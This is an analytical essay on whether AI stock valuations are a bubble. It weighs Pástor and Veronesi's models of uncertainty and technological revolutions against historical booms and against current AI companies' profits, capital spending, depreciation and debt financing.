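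Better evidence comes from company accounts. The spread of profitability among Nasdaq companies widened greatly in the late 1990s compared with that on the older exchanges, then narrowed sharply after 2000. Companies were also going public unusually early, so investors had little record to judge them by. Both facts suggest a lot of uncertainty, although we can't tell from them whether it was 3 percentage points or 1.

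Pástor and Veronesi also compared 2,691 Nasdaq companies. For two-thirds of them, the model could explain the price on the day of the peak without any uncertainty. Across the whole group, shares were more volatile at companies whose prices took more uncertainty to explain, with a correlation of 0.53 between volatility and the square of the uncertainty. The relation was positive at the end of every year from 1973 to 2002. The model also implies that Nasdaq as a whole should always be more volatile than the older exchanges, but before 1990 it was less volatile. Pástor and Veronesi suggest that Nasdaq was a poor stand-in for new technology in those years, since companies such as IBM traded in New York.

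Pástor and Veronesi argue that the prices of 2000 can be explained without irrationality, though they do not claim that investors were fully rational. They also say that nobody should take a Nasdaq bubble for granted until a model with irrational investors explains prices and volatility better than theirs. This puts the whole burden of proof on people who suspect a bubble, who could just as fairly ask for direct evidence of what investors believed about profits in March 2000. The model does not provide any.

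### 3Com, Palm and the limits on selling

Some prices in 2000 were wrong whatever investors believed about growth. On 2 March, eight days before the Nasdaq peak, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld organisers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders later that year, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share came with more than $140 worth of Palm. Yet 3Com closed at about $82, which valued everything else it owned at roughly minus $60 a share.

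Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler analysed the case in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). Uncertainty about Palm cannot explain the price gap, because a 3Com shareholder would receive the same Palm profits, large or small, as someone who bought Palm directly. Investors could in principle have bought 3Com shares and sold borrowed Palm shares (short selling). But the public held only a small part of Palm's shares, and few were available to borrow. The most optimistic buyers could therefore set the price at which all of Palm was valued, much as in Dalio's example of the founder who sells a few shares at a high price.

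Ofek and Richardson extended the argument to internet shares in general in *DotCom Mania* (2003). Where short selling is difficult, pessimists who don't own a share can't push its price down. Agreements called lock-ups also usually prevent founders and early investors from selling for some months after a company goes public. Many lock-ups ended in 2000, letting many new sellers into the market. If prices depended only on expected profits and risk, the end of a lock-up shouldn't affect them much, since everyone knows the date in advance.

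Pástor and Veronesi accept Lamont and Thaler's findings as good examples of apparent irrationality. Against Ofek and Richardson, they reply that nobody had shown that limits on short selling were strong enough to explain Nasdaq's high prices or their volatility. They give no separate answer on lock-ups. Their reply is strongest for Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Dell, which were together worth about $1.5 trillion at the peak, because investors can normally borrow the shares of companies that size easily. It is weaker for newly listed internet companies, which had few shares on the market and many insiders waiting to sell. The Palm case proves that at least one well-known technology share was mispriced, which makes it harder to assume that others were priced correctly but doesn't settle whether Nasdaq as a whole was too expensive.

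### Large and established AI companies

The 2003 model fits OpenAI and Anthropic well because they are young and have short financial records, but most of the companies leading the market are much older. With the model's own parameters, an initial uncertainty of 10 points falls to about 4.3 after ten years of reported profits and to 2.9 after 25. The initial uncertainty more than doubles the value of a company that pays no dividends. The uncertainty that remains after 25 years adds only about 7 per cent, if competition is still 15 years away.

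In a technological revolution, however, a company's age may be a poor guide to how uncertain its future is. Decades of selling software, advertising or chips reveal little about how much a company will earn from a technology it has only just begun to sell. Pástor and Veronesi similarly think that investors in the 1990s gave less weight to past experience because a "new era" seemed to be starting. Microsoft, the largest company they examined, had been public for 14 years, yet its shares still behaved as if investors were very unsure of its future.

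Size is a bigger obstacle, because the extra value comes from the best outcomes, and a company that already earns a noticeable part of all corporate profits cannot grow a hundredfold. Leaving out the very best outcomes cut Yahoo's market-to-book ratio by more than a quarter, and a company worth trillions has much less room to grow. Part of an established company's price also comes from its existing business, and AI makes only some of that part more uncertain. Uncertainty about growth can probably justify a moderately higher price for such a company, but not a doubling.

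The companies in the model finance themselves only with shareholders' money, not debt. Pástor and Veronesi say that borrowing would make no difference as long as it did not affect profitability, but that condition leaves out most of what worries Dalio. A company that has to cancel projects or sell assets to pay its lenders may not survive long enough to reach the good outcomes that made its shares valuable.

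Uncertainty could also raise the return investors require, which would lower share prices. The 2003 model treats uncertainty about a company's profits as specific to that company, so it does not raise the required return. Pástor and Veronesi considered this reasonable for young companies because they usually make up a small part of the market. In the Nasdaq study, uncertainty did raise the required return somewhat, and the calculations include this effect. Pástor and Veronesi also tested a direct link between Nasdaq's profits and the growth of consumer spending, and it made little difference. Nasdaq dividends paid for less than one-seventh of 1 per cent of American consumption in 1999.

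AI companies now make up a much larger part of the market, and their success or failure could affect the whole economy. That would make the risk systematic, as in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. Investors would then require a higher return, which would offset some of the increase in price that comes from uncertainty.

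## Why shares in a new technology can rise and fall without investor error

Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, is about technologies that end up changing the whole economy. In their earlier work, prices were high because growth was uncertain, and fell when profits disappointed. The 2009 paper adds that prices can fall while news about the technology is still good, because the technology's risk turns from idiosyncratic to systematic as it succeeds, which raises the discount rate.

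### A small trial before an irreversible choice

Pástor and Veronesi's model has a single household that owns everything and stands in for all investors. The household reinvests all output until a final date and cares only about its wealth on that date. The model starts with only an old economy, whose productivity fluctuates around an average that the household knows. Productivity is yearly output per unit of capital, which in the model equals profit divided by book value.

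Then an invention appears. Switching the old economy to it would change average productivity by an unknown amount, ψ (psi). The household initially thinks a loss as likely as a gain, so switching at once would add risk without expected benefit. Trying the invention on a small scale costs nothing in the model and provides information, so the household sets up a new economy that uses the invention but is too small to affect the household's wealth. Pástor and Veronesi compare this to dating someone before deciding whether to marry.

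The new economy's results gradually change the household's estimate of ψ and make it more precise. On a fixed date, the household either irreversibly converts the old economy to the new technology or leaves it as it is. If it doesn't convert, the technology continues at a small scale, as airships have. Pástor and Veronesi define a technological revolution as the period between invention and conversion, so there is no revolution if the old economy never adopts the technology.

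### How large the expected gain must be

The household converts the old economy if its estimate of ψ is at least

threshold = −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

with A = τ − (1 − e^(−φτ))/φ

The symbols have these meanings:

- τ is the number of years between the decision and the final date.
- φ is the speed at which productivity moves towards its average. A higher φ means that the economy gets the full gain sooner after conversion.
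- A is the number of years' worth of the full gain that the household will collect. It is smaller than τ because productivity takes time to adjust.
- κ is the fraction of capital lost in the conversion, and log is the natural logarithm.
- γ is the household's risk aversion, which is greater than 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the household's estimate of ψ on the decision date.

The first term is the gain needed to recover the cost of conversion, and the second is the extra gain needed to compensate for risk. Conversion adds Aψ to the logarithm of final wealth, and the household's uncertainty about that amount has standard deviation Aσ. With this kind of risk aversion, the household subtracts half of (γ − 1) times the variance, A²σ², from the gain it expects. Dividing by A turns the result into a yearly productivity gain.

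With illustrative inputs of no conversion cost, a risk aversion of 4, a φ of 0.5 and ten years left, A is 10 − (1 − e^(−5))/0.5, or 8.01, so the household collects about eight years' worth of the gain in ten years. If σ is 1 percentage point, the threshold is ½ × 3 × 8.01 × 0.01², or about 0.12 points a year. Tripling the uncertainty, to a σ of 3 points, makes the threshold nine times as high, or about 1.08 points a year.

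Pástor and Veronesi's inputs give a much higher hurdle. They assume that conversion costs 10 per cent of capital, 21 years remain after the decision, and the household's initial uncertainty is 4 points, which eight years of learning reduce to about 3.5. The expected gain must then be nearly 4 points a year, compared with the old technology's average productivity of about 12 per cent. Only about half a point of that gain covers the cost of conversion, and the rest compensates for risk. An invention has roughly a 2 per cent chance of clearing this hurdle.

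### Good news that lowers the price

While the new economy is small and conversion unlikely, the household could lose its whole stake in the invention without becoming noticeably poorer, so the risk is idiosyncratic. Uncertainty about ψ raises the price of new-economy shares through the convexity effect in the 2003 model. Good results raise expected profits and share prices.

Good results also make conversion more likely, and conversion ties the household's whole fortune to ψ. After conversion, new-economy shares pay little if the technology disappoints, when the household is poor, and a lot if it exceeds expectations, when the household is already rich. With a risk aversion of 4, doubling the household's wealth makes an extra dollar worth only a sixteenth as much to it. The household will therefore pay less for the shares, so their discount rate rises.

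The worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that σ is 3 points and the estimated gain is right at the threshold. If the household decides against conversion, uncertainty makes a new-economy share worth about 3 per cent more than if the same gain were certain. If it converts, uncertainty makes the share worth about 18 per cent less. The expected profits of the new economy are the same either way, since it uses the new technology already. The two prices are related by

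price with conversion / price without = e^(−γA²σ²)

which is 0.79 in this case, a difference of 21 per cent. With σ at 1 point the difference is only 2.5 per cent. With Pástor and Veronesi's own inputs it is about 80 per cent, mainly because the household has many more years of exposure to the risk.

Early in a revolution, a good year might raise the chance of conversion from 2 to 3 per cent. That hardly changes the discount rate, so the better profit outlook pushes the price up. Shortly before the decision, similar news might raise the chance from 40 to 60 per cent, which increases the discount rate and can outweigh the better outlook. This produces a boom followed by a fall. Old-economy shares decline slowly throughout, because the risk affects them too and they get no benefit from the technology until after conversion.

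The household converts even though this makes its shares less valuable, because it owns far more of the old economy than of the new and expects to end up richer by making the old economy more productive. Pástor and Veronesi found the same price pattern when they modelled many competing companies, each maximising its own market value. Each company gains from using the same technology as the others but ignores the risk that its own choice adds to the economy. In another version, the gains from the technology eventually go to workers instead of shareholders. With the same inputs, the boom and fall are then weaker but still occur.

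On the average path in their simulations, the new economy's market-to-book ratio falls by 2.9 from its peak over five years. But in a tenth of simulated revolutions the fall takes less than 2.6 years, and in a twentieth the ratio falls by more than 7.8. The boom and the fall are both larger when the technology is more uncertain at the start, or when the decision comes sooner and leaves less time for learning.

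### The Internet and the railroads

The model also makes predictions about beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to move by 2 per cent when the rest of the market moves by 1 per cent. Pástor and Veronesi tested the predictions on the spread of the Internet, using Nasdaq shares to represent the new economy and NYSE and Amex shares to represent the old one. They then tested them on the early American railroads, comparing railroad shares with the other shares traded in New York.

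| Prediction | Internet, 1992–2005 | Railroads, 1830–1861 |
|---|---|---|
| New-economy shares rise and then fall by more than old-economy shares | Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level; the older exchanges rose and fell much less | Railroad shares fell 58 per cent between June 1853 and October 1857, other shares 34 per cent |
| Both groups reach their low when large-scale adoption becomes certain | Low in October 2002 | Low in October 1857 |
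| New-economy beta rises sharply, then peaks at adoption | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then down to about 1.0 after 1857 |
| Volatility rises in both groups and is higher in the new economy | Nasdaq from 11 per cent in 1995 to 47 in early 2002; older exchanges from 8 to 21 | Sharp rise in 1857, to 33.5 per cent for railroads and 23.1 for other shares |
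| The old economy's productivity starts to rise after adoption | Average growth over three years went from 1 per cent in 2002 to 2.5 in 2004 and 2005 | No yearly figures; output per farm worker grew faster in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century |

When Pástor and Veronesi shortened the simulated revolution to six years, because the Internet had spread quickly, the new economy's beta rose from 0.7 to 1.65. The simulated market-to-book ratio fell by an average of 4.5 in the 2.7 years after its peak, close to the 5.3 fall in Nasdaq's actual ratio over the same length of time. They took most of their inputs from estimates in the earlier Nasdaq study rather than choosing them to reproduce this crash, but those estimates came partly from the same period.

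The railroad test matters because Pástor and Veronesi did not design the model with that episode in mind, but it uses little data. Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railroad companies, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns. Share prices also drifted down over much of the period, so the figures provide evidence of a fall but little information about a boom before it. However, railroads had higher prices relative to dividends than other companies for most of the period before the mid-1850s. Their price-dividend ratio fell from 24.9 in 1846 to 6.5 in 1857, while the ratio for other companies fell from 14.0 to 9.1.

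A banking panic also struck in October 1857, but Pástor and Veronesi cite the economist Frederic Mishkin's finding that interest rates had risen and share prices had fallen several months earlier. Investors were also demanding unusually high yields on risky company bonds compared with safe ones, which suggests that they wanted more reward for risk. The timing shows that the panic did not start the fall in share prices, but it does not show that the railroads did. A general rise in interest rates would have lowered share prices even if nobody had changed their view of railroad risk. That explanation is closer to Dalio's than to the 2009 model.

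Pástor and Veronesi also cite tests by other researchers. Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan studied 252 established companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Companies that launched before March 2000 took on more idiosyncratic risk, and later ones took on more systematic risk, as the model predicts. Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips studied industry booms from 1972 to 2004 and found that betas rose afterwards. Their results supported the model strongly in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to AI, where a few very large companies lead the market.

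### Why every revolution seems to end in a crash

In the model, investors never expect share prices to fall. Yet prices fall steeply at the end of the average simulated revolution, and Pástor and Veronesi say that such "bubbles" should be expected during technological revolutions. Both can be true because people identify revolutions only in hindsight.

Suppose that in the worked example, with σ at 3 points, the estimate is so close to the threshold that conversion has an even chance. A new-economy share will be worth 100 if the household decides against conversion and 79 if it goes ahead. The price just before the decision is about 89, slightly below the average because the household wants a reward for the risk. The share then either gains 12 per cent or loses 11 per cent. A historian who studies only adopted technologies will find the loss every time, even though investors had no reason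 to expect it.

New technologies are adopted only if they do much better than expected, so their shares must have risen on a run of good news before adoption. A historian who looks only at successful technologies will therefore find share-price booms. Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulations, of which only about 2 per cent ended in adoption. In those, returns were high at first and negative later. Across all 50,000, the average return was exactly what investors had expected.

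Real histories of bubbles have the same problem. They include railroads, electricity and the Internet because these changed the economy, and few people remember the share prices of inventions that stayed small. So an investor cannot use the crashes that ended earlier revolutions to predict what will happen to a technology whose success is still uncertain. Those crashes would help only if the investor knew that the technology would succeed and other investors did not. If everyone knew, the risk would already be systematic and prices would already be lower as a result.

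Even if Pástor is right that AI prices are a rational response to uncertainty, AI shares could lose half or three-quarters of their value, as the Nasdaq did. In the simulation of the Internet, the new economy's market value rose fivefold and then halved, although nobody in the model had made a mistake. Under this theory, saying that AI is "not a bubble" therefore doesn't mean that a crash is unlikely.

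The model conflicts with Dalio's October claim that the bubble is close to bursting. If investors in the model learn that a fall has become more likely, they immediately pay less for shares, until the expected return is high enough again. Rising bond yields, heavy borrowing and large share issues are public knowledge, so share prices should already reflect their effects. According to Advisor Perspectives, the models do not predict when the AI boom will end or whether it will end badly.

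That is weak evidence against Dalio, because Pástor and Veronesi assume, rather than derive, that investors use all available information correctly. Their model also has a constant riskless interest rate and no debt, so the trigger Dalio describes cannot occur in it. Even within the theory, a fall can be the most likely outcome, as in the earlier example where the price dropped in two cases out of three. Dalio could therefore be right that AI shares will probably fall soon, even if the market has made no error. The theory rules out only the stronger claim that shareholders should expect to lose money on average.

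### Few episodes and a date chosen afterwards

Two revolutions are a small sample for testing the theory. Frehen, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst (2013), in *New evidence on the first financial bubble*, added a much older case, the linked booms of 1720 in Britain, France and the Netherlands. They collected share prices from that year by hand and tied the boom to innovations in Atlantic trade and insurance. In a 2009 version of the study, they had found strong evidence of a revolution in insurance, based on the betas and volatility of new insurance companies. They judged the price movements consistent with Pástor and Veronesi's model. Their evidence also seemed inconsistent with theories that explain such booms by limits on short selling, which Ofek and Richardson had used for the Internet shares of the 1990s.

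Nobody can observe the date on which large-scale adoption becomes certain, which makes the tests easier to pass. Pástor and Veronesi put the end of the Internet revolution in 2002 because beta and volatility peaked and share prices reached their low then, so they cannot count the timing of each as a separate success for the model. But all three happened close together, and productivity grew faster afterwards, both of which support the model.

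The date for the railroads has better support from outside the stock market. In 1856, California got its first railroad, the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi, and the Illinois Central, then the longest railroad in the world, was completed. But large technologies spread over decades, so someone looking for a turning point could find milestones near many different dates.

### Shiller, Perez and the bicycle boom

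The economists Robert Shiller and Carlota Perez attribute the same booms to speculation. Shiller argues that excitement about an invention and high early profits lead people to pay irrational prices. Perez adds easy credit as a cause and argues that buyers eventually ignore a company's profits and buy only to resell at a higher price. Her account is closer to Dalio's than to Pástor's because of the role it gives to easy credit.

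Pástor and Veronesi reply that theories of investor psychology usually have no role for systematic risk, so these theories do not explain why Nasdaq's beta doubled. That is a fair challenge, although a shared change of mood could also raise beta if people who lost money on technology shares became nervous and sold other shares too. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality may have played a part, and that their model cannot explain the huge investment that often accompanies a technological revolution, because the household in the model invests almost nothing in the new technology before adopting it. In the 1990s, for example, companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused when the paper came out. The model's limitation matters for AI because much of the case for a bubble rests on spending on data centres and chips.

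Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, used the British bicycle boom of the 1890s to test the model against Perez's account. New designs and air-filled tyres had made cycling far more comfortable, and demand soared. Quinn's index of bicycle shares rose by more than 260 per cent between January and May 1896, then lost 76 per cent by the end of 1898. Of the 134 companies whose fate he could trace, 113 no longer existed in their original form by 1910.

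Volatility behaved as Pástor and Veronesi would predict. It was much higher for bicycle shares than for those of large established companies, and it peaked in June 1896, when bicycles were already in wide use. But share prices did not reach their low until 1900. More seriously, the model attributes the fall in prices to a rise in systematic risk, but the beta of bicycle shares, which measures that risk, never rose as predicted and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for most of the period. Quinn concluded that the evidence fitted Perez better, partly because newspapers of the time described people buying shares to sell them quickly at a profit.

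A defender of the model could answer that bicycles were a popular consumer product that did not change how the rest of the economy worked. Their risk would then have stayed idiosyncratic, and the model implies a beta near zero for such a technology. But then the model does not explain why bicycle shares boomed and crashed together. At least one large technology boom therefore seems to need a different explanation, and the AI boom might too.

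### A freely chosen adoption date

FARFE gave the 2009 paper the Ross Prize in September 2025 and praised it for showing how much can be learned by separating idiosyncratic from systematic uncertainty. The most damaging criticism came six months later, in Gutierrez and Ready's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (2026).

Gutierrez and Ready object to the model's fixed decision date, because no real economy gets only one chance to adopt a technology on a day set in advance. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which the household can switch to the new technology whenever it likes, and reported very similar results. Gutierrez and Ready ran that version with the original computer code and found that new-economy share prices rise steadily throughout the revolution and never crash.

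Pástor and Veronesi had shown only market-to-book ratios for this version, and those rise and then fall. A company's share price can rise even as its ratio falls. If its book value doubles while its market-to-book ratio drops from 4 to 3, its market value rises by half. In the later stages of the model, the new economy's profits are so high that book value grows faster than the ratio declines.

Gutierrez and Ready attribute the difference to how suddenly the expected adoption date changes. They show that the logarithm of the price is close to a weighted average of its value if the household converts now and its value if the household never converts. The weight on converting now is the fraction of the remaining time that the household expects to spend with the new technology.

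In the worked example with σ at 3 points, the gap between the two extremes is 21 per cent of the price. Suppose good news brings the expected date of adoption forward from ten years away to nine. The extra risk lowers the price by about 2.3 per cent, but if the news also raises the expected gain by half a point, that adds about 4 per cent, so the share rises overall. A crash requires news that moves adoption from "never" to "now". A fixed decision date makes that possible, because the household will never convert if its estimate is just below the hurdle on that day. If the household can wait, good news brings adoption closer gradually.

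They varied four of the main inputs in sixteen combinations. Prices rose and crashed in all sixteen when the date was fixed, and in none when it was free. They found crashes with more extreme inputs, but only for inventions that turned out at least four standard deviations better than expected. With those inputs, shocks to profitability also had to lose half their effect in under six months, whereas Pástor and Veronesi estimate about two years.

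The dot-com crash is also hard to explain by a higher discount rate, which should have lowered prices while expected profits were still rising. Gutierrez and Ready found that, among the Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, forecast and actual profitability both fell along with share prices. Pástor and Veronesi themselves attributed the crash to falling profitability in their 2006 study. The doubling of Nasdaq's beta still fits the version with a free date, because systematic risk also rises in that version, though too gradually to bring prices down.

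The claim that success itself causes a crash now looks doubtful, and Gutierrez and Ready reach a similar view when they apply their test to AI shares. Their criticism does not apply to the 2006 paper's argument from uncertain growth, which they treat as a separate mechanism, so investors could still see large losses without having made an error. That older argument is also the one that matches Stroukal's paraphrase of what Pástor said in Prague.

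## Profits, cash and debt compared with the dot-com years

According to the summary of Stroukal's column in e15, today's market leaders are profitable and cash-rich, unlike those of the dot-com boom, and the danger lies in debt instead. The warning about debt is more convincing than the contrast with the dot-com years. The largest AI companies make enormous profits, but so did the largest technology companies of 2000, and by the autumn of 2026 spending on AI was using up most of the cash that was supposed to set today's leaders apart.

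### The market leaders of 2000 also made money

Microsoft, Intel and Cisco led the market in 2000, and all three were profitable when the Nasdaq peaked. Amazon and many smaller internet companies were losing money. The table compares the three leaders' annual accounts for 2000 with two quarters of results from Alphabet, Google's parent company, taken from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

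| Company and period | Net profit ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2000 | 9.4 | 0.9 | under 10 |
| Intel, 2000 | 10.5 | 6.7 | about 52 |
| Cisco, year to July 2000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | about 18 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2025 | 35.0 | 24.0 | 49 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 26.5 | 51.4 | 121 |

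Microsoft and Cisco also had no long-term debt. The leaders of 2000 were safer than Alphabet was in late 2026, judged by spare cash and borrowing, but their shares still crashed. At its peak, Cisco was worth more than $500 billion, roughly 200 times that year's profit. It made a loss the following year, and by October 2002 its shares had lost more than four-fifths of their value.

The better contrast with 2000 is the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. Pástor and Veronesi's figures for the Nasdaq peak imply that the exchange as a whole traded at around 85 times its profits. Alphabet's ratio is much lower, though it depends heavily on the quarter used. The company earned $9.11 a share in the second quarter of 2026 (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, 2026) but only $2.12 in the third (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

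Most of that difference came from changes in the value of Alphabet's stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, which count towards its profit, rather than from Google's business. 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) puts the second-quarter gain on these stakes at $99 billion and the third-quarter loss at $8.7 billion. Alphabet's shares fell to about $291 on the evening of the third-quarter results. That price is 8 times a year's profit per share at the second-quarter rate and 34 times at the third-quarter rate. Without the investment loss, and ignoring tax, the third-quarter multiple is about 26.

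For the American market as a whole, the gap with 2000 is narrower. According to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), AI shares had pushed some valuation ratios of American indexes close to their dot-com peak by October 2025. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) compares shares with bonds, as Dalio did in June. Its measure divides average profits over ten years by the current share price, then subtracts the return on safe bonds. The result was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com boom. A ten-year average understates the current profits of fast-growing companies, but a version based on profits forecast for three years ahead was also unusually low. Without the thirty main AI shares, the ten-year measure was still around its lowest since 2007, so AI explains only part of the fall.

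### Four kinds of AI company

e15's headline for sharing the column says AI firms are profitable. By the Bank of England's count, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022. Their financial health varies widely.

Chipmakers have done best. Nvidia made a net profit of about $32 billion on revenue of $57 billion in the three months to October 2025, and the main index of semiconductor shares rose by 97 per cent in the first half of 2026. But chipmakers are vulnerable because most of this revenue comes from other companies' capital expenditure. If a handful of customers build fewer data centres, chip sales fall straight away, while a cloud company can keep renting out the computers it already has.

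The largest customers are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the big cloud and internet companies often called hyperscalers. The column's description fits them best, because most of them made large profits from advertising, software or shopping before the AI boom.

Specialised data-centre operators have no such business to fall back on. They borrow to buy chips and rent out the computing power, mostly to AI developers and larger cloud companies. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that unsecured bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, the best known of these operators, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18 per cent. Lenders who expected full repayment would accept a much lower yield. Gary Gensler, who ran the American securities regulator from 2021 to 2025, expects companies of this kind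 to fail first, according to Boháč, in *AI boom může skončit tvrdým pádem*.

The headline fits the model developers least well. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, doubts that developers can keep their customers for long. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), he points out that people can easily switch between AI models and that older models are good enough for most purposes, so developers face more competition than Google Search ever did.

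OpenAI's costs are revenue for cloud companies, whose spending is revenue for Nvidia. Nvidia's profits therefore depend partly on investors' willingness to cover OpenAI's losses. The column leaves this out of its contrast with the dot-com years.

### More than $700 billion of spending

Stroukal puts investment in data centres and chips at more than $400 billion for 2026. But in *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the latest guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Stroukal's figure would fit 2025 better, when they were spending about $114 billion a quarter by the autumn.

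Some of this money goes on things other than AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. If the non-cloud share is the same for the whole year, the total without it is still about $650 billion. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a higher July estimate of nearly $800 billion for the hyperscalers, which includes some leases and advance payments by customers. "More than $400 billion" is literally true, but it greatly understates the point Stroukal concedes to the sceptics.

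The spending has reduced free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft did better than investors had expected, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that depend more on outside money.

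Alphabet's free cash flow shortfall of $9.1 billion in the third quarter was partly temporary. A European fine, a build-up of inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, capital expenditure was 104 per cent of operating cash flow, not 121 per cent. Even so, as Rijo records, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter and bought back no shares, though it had been doing so a year earlier.

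Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the company would then miss the opportunity. "We can fund this plan," he said. He believes that Amazon's cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and says they will be profitable once their revenue has grown. Google's cloud revenue has already doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and the division's operating profit has tripled to $11.1 billion. Few of the companies that laid optical fibre in the 1990s could have reported similar results.

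Strong demand doesn't guarantee a good return, because the return also depends on when the money arrives. The Czech investor Jan Vašík, whom Boháč interviewed, thinks an excellent investment becomes an average one if it pays for itself in seven years instead of five. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $100 due in five years is worth $62 today, and $100 due in seven years is worth $51. The two-year delay cuts the present value by 17 per cent, even if the technology works as well as hoped.

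### Depreciation and the cost of new servers

Profits have held up better than cash because companies pay for equipment such as servers upfront but deduct the cost from profit over the equipment's useful life, as depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation from profit.

Companies use their own judgement to set the useful life of their equipment. Alphabet told investors that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally lasted six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to forty years. On those proportions, it bought roughly $33 billion of servers and networking equipment in the quarter, or $134 billion at a yearly rate. One year's purchases on that scale add $22 billion to yearly costs if the equipment lasts six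 years, $33 billion if it lasts four and $45 billion if it lasts three. The difference between six years and four equals about 7 per cent of Alphabet's current operating profit, so a shorter life for one year's purchases would matter but would not turn its profits into losses.

The delay matters more than the choice of lifespan. If Alphabet kept buying $134 billion of this equipment every year, the yearly depreciation charge would reach $134 billion after six years, or sooner with a shorter lifespan. Depreciation on everything the company owns is now about $33 billion a year. The new equipment would therefore have to bring in roughly $100 billion more a year, after electricity and other running costs, to keep operating profit at about $160 billion. A price-earnings ratio based on today's profits includes very little of that cost.

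Companies disagree about how long the equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The Bank of England considers the evidence mixed. Chips are scarce and customers still want older ones, which suggests long useful lives, but rapid innovation could make them obsolete sooner. Vašík treats longer depreciation periods as one of five warning signs, because they can keep reported profits high while the business gets worse.

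### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppliers can also raise their own sales by investing in their customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. It now has $3 billion less cash and a stake in the developer. The stake is a good investment if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker has given its chips away.

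Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel did something similar in the dot-com years, when they lent money to telephone and internet companies that bought their products. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost the loans and the future sales.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has reviewed 14 such AI deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarise the review in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, or about 68 cents of finance for each dollar promised. If an important recipient got into trouble, its suppliers would lose expected sales and the value of their investments at the same time, and the debt in these deals would become less safe.

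Not every deal between related companies is suspect. Alphabet's $568 billion order backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The contract is only 3 per cent of the backlog. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. A year later, Faisal reports, the Bank of England drew attention to Nvidia's guarantees for companies across the AI supply chain, which some investors call the "Bank of Nvidia". A guarantee requires no cash at first, so it can support sales without appearing as a loan to a customer.

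### From bonds to private credit

Borrowing on this scale is recent. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, says in the conversation with Krugman that debt was not yet a main worry when he first wrote about an AI bubble in October 2025. Until then, cash flow had paid for most of the spending. In December, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed externally, mostly through debt. Analysts have since raised their forecasts of hyperscaler spending in 2028, from less than $600 billion in December to more than $1 trillion by July.

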